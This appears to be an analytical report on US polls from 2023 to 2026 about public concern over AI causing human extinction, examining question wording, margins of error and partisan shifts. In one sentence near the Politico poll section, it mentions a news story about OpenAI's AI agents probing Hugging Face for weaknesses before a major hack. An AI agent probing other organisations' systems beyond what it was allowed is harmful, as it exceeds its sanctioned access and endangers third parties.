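The observed difference was 4 points, so the supporters' arguments could have raised support by as much as 11.5 points or lowered it by as much as 3.5. YouGov would have needed about 1,160 people in each group to distinguish a 4-point effect from chance. The original poll had more than 20,000 respondents, several times the number needed.

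The balanced version was also not completely balanced, because it attributed the case for a pause to more than 1,000 technology leaders and the case against it to unnamed "critics". That may be one reason why adding the critics' arguments lowered support by only one percentage point. Rethink Priorities also presented both sides that month, in different words, and found 51% in favour. None of YouGov's versions mentioned who would enforce a pause or what it might cost, so the experiment can't show how firm the support was.

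The largest gap in the table is between two identically worded questions. The original question drew 69% support on 3 April and 61% a few days later. The margin of error for this difference is about 5.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov pointed out that the original poll took place shortly after the open letter came out, and some of the enthusiasm may have faded. AI Impacts lists another YouGov poll from June 2023 with 56% support for a six-month pause, about the same as for the plain version in April. The question's position in the survey may also have mattered. On 3 April it followed a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, but in the follow-up it came after a long series of questions about extinction. If thinking about extinction makes people more cautious about AI, support should have been higher in the follow-up, but it was lower.

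Between the two polls, support for a pause fell by 8 points for some reason other than wording. If the reason was fading attention to the letter, concern about extinction could have fallen too, and the new questionnaire might then have raised it back to 46%. YouGov's matching totals do not rule this out.

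## One YouGov question repeated from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has repeated its April 2023 question about concern over AI causing human extinction several times with new samples. Few questions about AI have been repeated this often. The statistics website Our World in Data tracks two YouGov series, but they are about job automation and whether robots will surpass human intelligence. The wording of the extinction question has hardly changed. In 2026 YouGov wrote "artificial intelligence (AI)" where the 2023 version had only "AI".

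| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

The November 2023 result is from YouGov (2023), the late 2024 result from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, both 2025 results from YouGov (2025), and the latest from YouGov's *AI* (2026). In September 2026, YouGov also published answers by ideology, which showed that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

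Concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024, then climbed back almost to where it started. The share who were very concerned was 19% in the first poll, 18% in November 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026.

### Which changes are larger than chance

The rise from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in April 2026 is a good test case, because the two samples were almost the same size. The simple margin of error for the difference is:

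1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,099) = 0.041, or 4.1 points

This margin is too narrow because it ignores weighting. YouGov published a margin of 3.8 points for the April 2026 poll, while the simple formula gives 3.0, so weighting widened the margin by a factor of about 1.29. If weighting had the same effect on the other poll, the margin for the difference is 5.2 points, well below the 9-point rise.

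The next table applies the same correction to the other comparisons. It assumes that the March 2025 poll had about 1,100 respondents, like the polls before and after it.

| Comparison | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to November 2023 | −3 | 2.9 |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 | 4.6 |
| Late 2024 to March 2025 | +1 | 5.2 |
| March 2025 to June 2025 | +6 | 5.2 |
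| June 2025 to April 2026 | +2 | 5.3 |
| April 2023 to April 2026 | −1 | 3.9 |

The fall by late 2024 was too large to be explained by chance. The changes from April to November 2023 and from March to June 2025 are borderline, since rounding alone could move either by a point. Over the full three years there is no detectable change, although the margin of error allows for anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3.

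### Changes in the samples and the questionnaire

Both one-day polls in 2023 covered all adults, while the June 2025 and April 2026 polls covered only adult citizens. As with the two April 2023 polls, this difference is too small to matter much.

The questions asked before the one on extinction are a bigger problem. On 3 April 2023, respondents answered two questions about AI before it. In April 2026, it was the last of the 30 questions that YouGov published. Before reaching it, respondents had said whether they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, compared AI with professionals at tasks such as surgery and stand-up comedy, and rated their concern about ten harms drawn at random from a list of 15. They had also been asked whether AI might become conscious and who should be liable if a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

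The published results from late 2024 and 2025 cover many of the same topics, so the last four readings in the series (36%, 37%, 43% and 45%) probably come from similar questionnaires. That makes the recent rise better evidence of a change in opinion than the earlier fall, which coincided with a move from one-day polls to these longer surveys. Their questions about deepfakes and lost jobs may make extinction seem either more or less plausible to respondents. Without a split-sample experiment, nobody can tell how much of the 7-point drop after November 2023 was a change of opinion.

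The total for concern also doesn't show movement between "not concerned" and "not sure". In April 2023, 40% were not very or not at all concerned and 13% were not sure. The unconcerned share rose to 47% by November 2023, a much clearer change than the 3-point fall in concern. In April 2026 it was down to 38%, but 18% were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion, about 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023 and 54% in April 2026. So more people were unsure in 2026 than in April 2023, but the balance among the rest was about the same.

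### Concern about extinction rose with other worries about AI

Several other answers in the same surveys moved at the same time.

| | Late 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be negative | 34% | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| Very concerned about misleading deepfakes | – | 58% | 63% | 63% |
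| Very concerned about dependence on technology | – | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | – | 41% | 46% | 47% |

Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by 6 points and strong concern about each of the three listed harms rose by 5. All of them then levelled off. These figures fit a general decline in Americans' opinion of AI better than persuasion by a specific argument about extinction. People who have come to dislike the technology may report more concern about whatever harm the pollster names, while an argument about extinction would give them little reason to worry more about face-to-face contact, and that worry rose by almost as much.

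But the share of workers who were concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay was about the same in June 2025 (35%) and April 2026 (36%) as in July 2023.

Who is concerned may also have changed, even though the national total has been stable. Among under-30s, concern fell from 60% in YouGov's second poll of April 2023 to 43% in April 2026, while among people aged 65 and over it rose from 30% to 44%. Both changes are probably larger than chance would produce, although the different opening questions in 2023 may have contributed. Young people's concern about the use of AI in daily life, however, was still rising in June 2026, according to a survey described in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

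### The divide between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the liberal figure had risen to 61%, while the conservative figure was almost unchanged at 44%.

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be a sampling accident. Even if each poll had included only 200 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be about 12 points after allowing for weighting. If a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else's views changed, the rise would add almost 5 points to the national figure.

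It is less clear which 2023 poll supplied the baseline. Both groups' figures are below the national 46% of April 2023, so if they came from that month, moderates and people who gave no ideology must have been more concerned than either group. The November poll, with a national figure of 43%, fits better.

Five months earlier, YouGov broke the answers down by party instead of ideology, and those results do not clearly show a divide this wide.

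| April 2026 | Concerned | Not concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| Independents | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Republicans | 48% | 35% | 17% |

The 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is well within the margin of error, which is about 10 points for groups of this size. The gap exists because more Republicans were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned. Independents stood out more than either party.

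One possibility is that the divide opened over the summer. Another is that it already existed in April and the party figures concealed it, because many Democrats are not liberals. Suppose that 60% of Democrats are liberals and that 61% of those liberals were already concerned in April. The party's total of 52% would then require this share among the other Democrats:

(52 − 0.6 × 61) / 0.4 = 38.5%

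That is close to the figure for independents, so it is quite plausible. The April poll therefore does not prove that liberals changed their minds after April. A September breakdown by party, or an April breakdown by ideology, would show whether they did.

A party gap also appeared earlier in 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI. Of the 2,177 adult citizens surveyed between 18 February and 1 March, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. Among Democrats 46% were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. When YouGov asked about AI in April, concern was 11 points higher among Republicans and 6 points higher among Democrats. Republicans may be comfortable with technology in general but wary of AI in particular. However, the samples were small enough that the party gap could have been the same size on both questions.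 Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, about the same as everyone else.

### Why Pew found the parties equally concerned

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 members of its probability panel whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

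The trends in Pew's and YouGov's surveys are similar, even though this result looks like the opposite of YouGov's from September 2026. Concern among Democrats in Pew's surveys rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans it fell by 9 points after 2023, which puts the 2023 figure at about 59%. Republicans therefore led by about 13 points in 2023 and trailed by one in 2025, when the parties were changing places. In YouGov's series, the balance between conservatives and liberals shifted in the same direction, by 20 points in about three years.

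Other surveys from the months after Pew's also found little political division. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and described AI as "not a polarized issue", apart from differences in trust in scientists. That same month (according to the longer report by Travis M.), Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychology studies and tools for better reasoning, asked people in the United States about 16 concerns over AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. This result can't rule out a small effect, and averaging the 16 concerns could hide a gap on one of them.

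Pew's and YouGov's results therefore probably differ more because of the date, and because YouGov grouped respondents by ideology, than because of the question. When YouGov reported answers to its extinction question by party, ten months after Pew's survey, the two parties were still close together.

The choice of question can still affect which party looks more worried. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans but only 12% of Democrats picked robots or AI. Climate change took up one of the three choices for 56% of Democrats, compared with 12% of Republicans. The Yahoo/YouGov poll two months later let people call any number of predictions likely, and Republicans were still 9 points more likely than Democrats to expect AI to destroy humanity. Yet in April 2026 Republicans were no more concerned than Democrats.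 Either opinion shifted over the winter, or some Democrats who think the danger unlikely are concerned about it anyway.

### The Economist/YouGov poll of September 2026

YouGov asked about AI's risks more generally in a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September 2026. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. If the three groups were equally large, the national figure would be about 42%.

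This 24-point party gap is much larger than the April gap on extinction, but the two are not directly comparable. AI's risks include job losses, fraud and deepfakes, so a person can call them very serious without thinking of extinction. The September figures also count only the strongest answer, which Republicans seem to choose less often than Democrats when asked about AI's harms. In the April survey, 59% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were very concerned about AI replacing jobs, a gap of 17 points. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the totals were 81% and 79%, a gap of 2 points. For the creation of harmful weapons, the gap narrowed less, from 10 points in strong concern to 6 in total concern.

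Many of the Republicans who did not call AI's risks very serious may have called them somewhat serious. The poll is therefore good evidence that Democrats feel more strongly about AI's risks, but weaker evidence that Republicans dismiss them.

The extinction result for liberals and conservatives combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned, so it does not have this weakness. It is therefore the more persuasive evidence of a political divide, even though the gap is smaller.

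### Possible reasons for the divide

One explanation is that Democrats and liberals distrust the people now in charge of controlling AI, which would give them a reason to worry more even if their view of the technology itself has not changed. Pew found in March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. By contrast, 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, which suggests that Democrats were not just sceptical of regulators in general. Early in 2026, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly.

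The change of president could explain why concern fell among Republicans in Pew's surveys. But Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president, and conservatives' concern about extinction has stayed level since 2023 instead of falling. Distrust of the government may have added to a rise that was already under way for other reasons.

Liberals may also have become more worried about extinction as part of a broader turn against AI over its social effects. In the survey on technology in general, Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about technology's effects on the environment (75% against 39%) and on economic inequality (70% against 44%). In a March poll for The Economist, liberals were also less likely to expect positive effects from AI (YouGov, 2026). This explanation is consistent with the results from 2025, when concern about extinction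 rose together with concern about more ordinary harms. If this explanation is right, some of the liberals who have become concerned about extinction since 2023 may be expressing a low opinion of AI without thinking extinction is any more likely than before.

Differences in experience with AI are a less promising explanation. In the same March poll, regular users of AI were more likely to expect positive effects than negative ones (39% against 26%), while 60% of people who had never used it or seen it used expected mostly or entirely negative effects. If liberals used AI less, they might therefore view it more negatively. But in April 2023 frequent users were more concerned about extinction, so using AI less would not necessarily make people more afraid of extinction.

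Warnings about extinction from AI insiders may have contributed to the September result. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described such warnings spreading on social media that month, and Lost Coast Outpost's *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026) reported one from David Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The warnings could explain a sudden rise, but only among people YouGov interviewed after they appeared. They would also have had to affect liberals much more than conservatives, either because liberals were more likely to see them or because they were more inclined to believe them.

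Finally, the group of people who call themselves liberal changed between 2023 and 2026. If Americans who worry about AI have become more likely to call themselves liberal, the liberal figure would rise without anyone becoming more worried. A 19-point change would take a great deal of switching, so this can't be the main cause. YouGov could measure the effect by returning to panel members who answered in 2023 and grouping them by the ideology they gave then.

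## Polls that ask whether AI could threaten humanity

YouGov's repeated question measures concern. Other polls have asked whether AI could threaten humanity, or how large the risk is, and they usually report higher totals. In May 2023, 61% of American adults agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk. In a YouGov poll that summer for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for government action on AI's dangers, 76% of voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In September 2026, 63% of adults told Public First that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A person could give any of these answers and still think extinction very unlikely.

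### The Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023

The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online between 9 and 15 May 2023. According to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Ipsos (2023) summarised the majority's view as a belief that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future". In this wording, such harm is only possible, and even if it occurred, it would put humanity's future at risk without necessarily ending it.

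Many of those who agreed probably did not agree strongly. Reuters reported that 32% of evangelical Christians and 24% of other Christians strongly agreed, both far below the 61% of all respondents who agreed.

Other answers in the same survey suggest how much the hedges matter. Only 52% said AI is bad for humanity, so at least 9% of the sample agreed that it could put humanity's future at risk but did not call it bad. Ipsos found a similar gap in August 2025. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that 58% in that poll saw a possible risk to humankind's future, while 47% called AI bad for humanity. These answers are consistent if people think AI will probably do as much good as harm but might cause a disaster.

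The drop from 61% to 58% is not good evidence that fewer people believed in the danger. In 2023, Ipsos used its own opt-in panel, other firms' panels and "river" sampling, which means recruiting people while they browse the web. For the 2025 poll, described in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), it used a probability sample of 4,446 adults. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed was also higher, at about 22% instead of 17%. Among people who gave an opinion, the balance hardly moved:

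2023: 61 / (61 + 22) = 73%

2025: 58 / (58 + 20) = 74%

### What people mean when they agree that AI "could" do it

Taken literally, the statement "AI could destroy humanity" is true if there is any chance of it happening. A person who puts that chance at 10% should therefore agree with the statement but reject the prediction that "AI will destroy humanity."

Suppose that among 100 people, 10 think there is no chance of AI destroying humanity, 35 put the chance at 1%, 30 at 10% and 25 at 60%. If everyone takes "could" literally, 90 will agree that AI could destroy humanity. If people agree only when the chance seems worth mentioning, say 10% or more, 55 will. If the poll asks instead whether AI is more likely than not to destroy humanity, 25 will say yes. The same beliefs could therefore produce a result of 90%, 55% or 25%, depending on the question's wording and how people interpret it.

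Respondents don't seem to take "could" entirely literally. In April 2023, only 10% told YouGov that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, so up to 90% might have agreed that it could. That is well above the 61% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a month later. Many people apparently want more than a bare possibility before they agree, but nobody knows how much more, so the 61% doesn't show how many Americans think the chance is above 1%, 5% or any other level.

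The AI Policy Institute's question added more room for doubt, since AI only had to be able to "pose a threat" and could do so "eventually". Someone might see a 10% chance that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten human existence, and a 10% chance that such an AI would actually kill everyone. That person's estimate for extinction is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

They could still truthfully say that AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race.

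Questions worded with "will" do not always produce low figures, because the answer options can still let respondents express doubt. The Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central, which produced a figure of 53%, included the option "somewhat likely".

An agree/disagree format can raise the total further. It is easier to imagine one way that AI might go wrong than to rule out every way, so a person who has never thought about the subject has little reason to disagree. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement, pushes in the same direction. If 10% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents would have agreed with anything, the share among the others was:

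(61 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 57%

If 20% would have agreed with anything, it was 51%. Acquiescence would have to be very common to account for most of the result.

Agreeing with every statement in a poll probably isn't that common. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025, 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits. That figure includes anyone who agreed with every statement, so such people made up at most 36% of the sample, and presumably far less. Respondents also rejected some harsh statements about AI. For example, 49.5% disagreed that creating it would be wrong regardless of the benefits.

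### The Politico poll of September 2026

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, asking them to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The table combines results reported by The Express Tribune and Sputnik.

| Answer | Share | Share giving this answer or a stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% |
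| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% |
| Small risk | 15% | 78% |
| No risk | 7% | – |
| No opinion given | about 15% | – |

In one poll, 17% of Americans thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 37% saw at least a significant risk, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 78% saw some risk. Any of these figures would make an accurate headline. Sputnik led with the 78%, while Common Dreams put the 63% in its headline. The same data would also support a reassuring headline, since 22% saw little or no risk.

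The total depends most on whether it includes "moderate", the most common answer. Including it raises the total from 37% to 63%, a majority. People without a firm view may have chosen "moderate" because it was the middle of the five levels of risk. The 63% is a reasonable summary if it is labeled "at least moderate", but readers would learn more from all five percentages.

News reports paraphrase the question and some of the answers, and the differences could matter. The Express Tribune refers to AI "eventually" destroying humanity, while Landymore mentions no time frame. Sputnik describes the weakest level of risk as small, but Landymore calls it "very small". If the questionnaire said "very small", people who thought the risk was small but not very small had no exact option and may have chosen "moderate". The 78% would also include people who thought the risk was very small.

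The word "risk" causes another difficulty, because people use it for a mixture of how likely something is and how bad it would be. A patient might call a 1% chance of dying in an operation a significant risk. Sputnik's article mentions two Anthropic employees who put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. A respondent who accepted that estimate could have told Public First that the risk was moderate or significant and still called extinction unlikely in The Argument's poll.

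These polls could have produced different results even if opinion did not change. In Jain's report on The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction likely, which falls between Public First's 17% and 37%. The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll falls between Public First's 37% and 63%. The same beliefs could produce all of these figures if respondents took "likely" in The Argument's poll to mean a very high risk, and "somewhat likely" in YouGov's to include some moderate risks. This is only one possible explanation, because the polls also differed in date and sample.

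Of the answers, only "almost certain" describes a probability. The 17% who chose it made by far the strongest claim, but careless respondents can inflate this figure more easily than the others. If Public First always listed this option first, some people may have picked it because of its position.

The size of the partisan gap also depends on which answers are counted. Landymore reports an even split between Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's voters among those who answered "almost certain". But 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Even with only 500 people in each group, the simple margin of error for that difference would be about 6 points, so the 10-point gap is probably real.

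In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, the pattern was reversed, with 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreeing that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. The two polls asked different questions and grouped people by their votes in different elections, but the reversal matches the changes in Pew's and YouGov's surveys. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll showed almost no party gap, with 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats saying AI could threaten human existence. YouGov would have needed about 1,500 voters from each party to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

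Not everyone who saw a risk wanted to pause AI development. Public First asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because more advanced systems could bring large benefits. Forty-eight percent chose to pause and 31% to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Opinion was closer on a question about international competition. According to Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would accept the risks to keep the lead.

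### Warnings and denials around the September poll

In the week before Public First began its fieldwork, a researcher left Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the idea.

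On 14 September, the second of three days of fieldwork, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Ortutay and Sanders reported that he also opposed a slowdown because it might give China an advantage.

Landymore concluded from the poll that most of the public was "buying" what AI leaders were saying. But the poll can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, because Public First did not publish answers to the same question from before the warnings. The total could have risen to 63%, stayed there all along, or even fallen, if Trump's dismissal had more influence than the warnings. Earlier polls by other firms are a poor substitute. For example, the 58% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025 isn't directly comparable to Politico's 63%, because Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while Public First asked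 how large the risk was.

Two polls that asked the same question of about 2,064 people each could have detected a change of roughly 3 points, or somewhat more after allowing for weighting. The warnings would not be the only possible cause of such a change. The Express Tribune article linked to another story from that week that could also have frightened people, about OpenAI's AI agents probing the AI company Hugging Face for weaknesses before a major hack.

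Public First could look for an effect of Trump's remark by comparing respondents from 13 September with those from 15 September. With about 690 interviews a day, the simple margin of error for the difference would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.63 × 0.37 / 690) = 0.051, or 5.1 points

It would be about 9 points for Trump voters, the group most likely to respond to the remark, if they made up a third of the sample. People who answer on the first day of a survey may also differ from those who answer on the last.

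Another question in the poll measured whether Americans thought the warnings were sincere, but not what effect the warnings had. About half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought they say so to market their products as powerful or important. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 13% of the sample saw one without saying that the leaders were sincere, and must have had some other reason for seeing it.

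Altman's testimony about AI before Congress on 16 May 2023 could not have affected that month's Reuters/Ipsos result, because Ipsos had finished its interviews the day before. Reuters reported the two together, which could make the testimony look like a cause.

### Who paid for the polls

Ipsos conducted the 2023 poll for Thomson Reuters, the parent company of the Reuters news agency, and Public First conducted the 2026 poll for Politico. News organisations don't usually campaign for a particular AI policy, but they benefit from a striking result. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned its poll from YouGov, had a direct interest in showing that voters shared its worries.

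Critics of advocacy polls argue that a sponsor can get the answer it wants without falsifying anything, by asking about possibilities, choosing vivid examples, and publishing only the helpful results. The AI Policy Institute reported that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a "catastrophic event". That phrase could cover a plane crash or a long power cut, so people could agree without thinking of extinction. It also reported that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This wording presupposes a risk, and even someone who doubts there is one may find it hard to oppose preventing extinction.

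A clearer example of suggestive wording comes from the advocacy group Demand Progress, whose *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". The question itself suggested several dangerous uses to respondents who had not thought of any. Even so, only 63% of adults and 66% of registered voters said yes. That is at least 10 points below the AI Policy Institute's result for a threat to human existence, which is a much stronger claim. The short time frame may have lowered the figure, and 18% of the voters chose "unsure". Suggestive examples therefore don't guarantee a higher figure than other wordings.

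Advocacy groups can reply that an established firm did the interviews, that publishing a question's wording lets anyone criticise it, and that pollsters without a campaign to support get similar results. The last point has some support. The AI Policy Institute's 76% is 15 points above the Reuters/Ipsos figure from a few months earlier, but only 3 points above the 73% among Ipsos's respondents who gave an opinion. If the institute's poll had no "not sure" option, that alone could explain most of the gap. Quinnipiac University Poll also found 73% in September 2026, although it asked about concern.

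However, Ipsos also asked what AI "could" do. The similar results are evidence that the AI Policy Institute's figure was not unusually high for this type of question, but they don't show that the question is a good measure of how many people expect extinction. Advocates can also use polls they did not pay for. In the Reuters article, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause, described the public's view as "consistent with the need to take action". Ipsos's respondents agreed only that AI could put humanity's future at risk, which people can believe without supporting a pause.

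## The 2023 Rethink Priorities survey with time limits and finer answers

On 14 April 2023, three days after YouGov finished its second poll, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans its own versions of several YouGov questions. The survey, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), added time limits to the extinction question, used different answer labels and replaced the question about concern. Nine percent of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When YouGov asked without a time limit, 44% said extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely.

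The 2,444 respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and earned about 93 cents for a five-minute survey. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people interested in AI had no special reason to join. Rethink Priorities set no quotas for age, party or other traits, and instead used multilevel regression and poststratification to match the results to the population. The researchers fitted a model that predicts a person's answers from traits such as age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. They then applied it to every combination of those traits and averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of American adults with that combination.

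Like ordinary weighting, this can't correct for traits the model leaves out. Elsey and Moss checked one such trait, how often people used the internet, by weighting the sample on it, and the results barely changed. An online survey still misses people who are never online, about 7% of adults in 2021. Even if all of them expected AI to wipe out humanity within ten years, the national figure would rise from 9% to only about 15% (0.93 × 9 + 7).

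### Why the figures were lower than YouGov's

| Poll | Cause of extinction | Deadline | Share who called it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI | None | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities | AI | 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | AI | 10 years | 9% |
| YouGov | Any | 1,000 years | 51% |
| YouGov | Any | 10 years | 18% |

YouGov's figures count everyone who answered "somewhat likely" or higher, and Rethink Priorities' count "moderately likely" or higher.

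Rethink Priorities asked the same people about both periods, and the extra 40 years raised the share from 9% to 22%. The deadline also made a large difference when YouGov asked about extinction from any cause.

YouGov's 18% for extinction from any cause within ten years roughly indicates what it would have found if it had set the same deadline for AI. Extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so consistent respondents would have produced a figure of 18% or less. The deadline would then explain at least 26 of the 35 points between 44% and 9%, leaving at most 9 for everything else. These limits are not firm, because 16% were unsure about the next decade and people sometimes rate a named cause as more likely than extinction in general.

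The answer labels may explain part of the remaining difference. Rethink Priorities offered "only slightly likely" as an answer and left it out of its totals of 9% and 22%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might choose "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll, and so count toward its 44%, but choose "only slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities' survey. Rethink Priorities later wrote that 66% had answered "not at all likely" in April. If that figure is for the ten-year question, which seems the better fit, the same data could have supported a headline that a third of Americans see some chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade.

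The new labels and sample hardly changed the result when both organisations asked, with no deadline, whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In YouGov's first April poll, 63% said that it probably would or already had. Rethink Priorities found 67%, counting "moderately likely" and stronger answers. But just 15% chose "only slightly likely", according to AI Impacts. The labels could matter more for extinction, which many people think has only a small chance of happening.

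The sample may also have contained fewer careless respondents, because Rethink Priorities kept only people who passed two attention checks. Excluding the others can't have had a large effect by itself, since only 79 of the 2,523 people sampled are missing from the results for any reason. If all 79 had expected extinction within ten years, including them would have raised the 9% to about 12%.

Finally, YouGov asked about AI as part of its list of nine causes, while Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by AI before presenting its own list. That order may have lowered Rethink Priorities' figures, but neither poll shows by how much.

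Rethink Priorities could have separated the effect of the deadline from that of the labels by randomly dividing its sample into four groups, one for each combination of deadline or no deadline and its own labels or YouGov's. With 2,444 people, the margin of error for each effect would have been about 4 points.

### What "concerned about the possibility" means

YouGov had asked how concerned people were "about the possibility" of AI ending the human race. Elsey and Moss pointed out that respondents could take this as a question about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some combination. A respondent might put the chance at 1%, think extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, and not have thought about AI all month. She could honestly answer "not very concerned", "very concerned" or "not at all concerned", depending on how she understood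 the question.

People also don't take survey questions completely literally. They guess what the pollster wants to know and think about how their answer makes them look. Someone who considers extinction by AI very unlikely may still hesitate to say that the end of the human race doesn't concern them, which would raise the reported level of concern.

YouGov's own results suggest that the effect was limited. In its second poll, concern about nine possible causes of extinction ranged from 25% for an alien invasion to 66% for nuclear weapons, and mostly followed the likelihood ratings. People who considered only how bad extinction would be should have been equally concerned about all nine, since the outcome was the same. These people would presumably also have said they were "very concerned", but only 18% gave that answer about AI, so they can't make up most of the 46% who were concerned about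 it.

### Worry in daily life

Elsey and Moss instead asked how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all.

Unlike YouGov's question, this one covers every negative effect of AI, including job losses and deepfakes, and asks how much people worry from day to day. A person can take the danger of nuclear war seriously and go weeks without worrying about it. Elsey and Moss found that worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to be harmful on balance than with expecting extinction within 50 years. They had no figures for how much people worry about other issues, so it is hard to say whether 72% is unusual.

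If people count extinction among AI's negative effects, the answers set a rough upper limit of 28% on the share who worried about it at least a fair amount. YouGov found 46% concerned about extinction that month, so at least 18% of adults would have called themselves concerned about it while worrying little or not at all.

Rethink Priorities repeated the worry question in three later US surveys.

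| Date | Respondents | Not at all | Only a little bit | A fair amount | A lot or nearly all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 2,444 | 27% | 44% | 21% | 8% |
| June 2023 | 2,407 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 8% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 19% | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 19% | 37% | 29% | about 15% |

Most of the increase in worry came between June 2023 and the summer of 2024, the period covered by *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024). Rethink Priorities found only a slight further rise in early 2025 and suggested that worry might be levelling off. The change over the whole period was modest. A randomly chosen respondent from early 2025 would have a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

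By March 2025, concern about extinction had fallen to 37% in YouGov's polls, while daily worry about AI had risen. Changes to YouGov's questionnaire may explain part of the fall, but the opposite trends are further evidence that the two questions measure different attitudes. General concern has changed little since then. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier.

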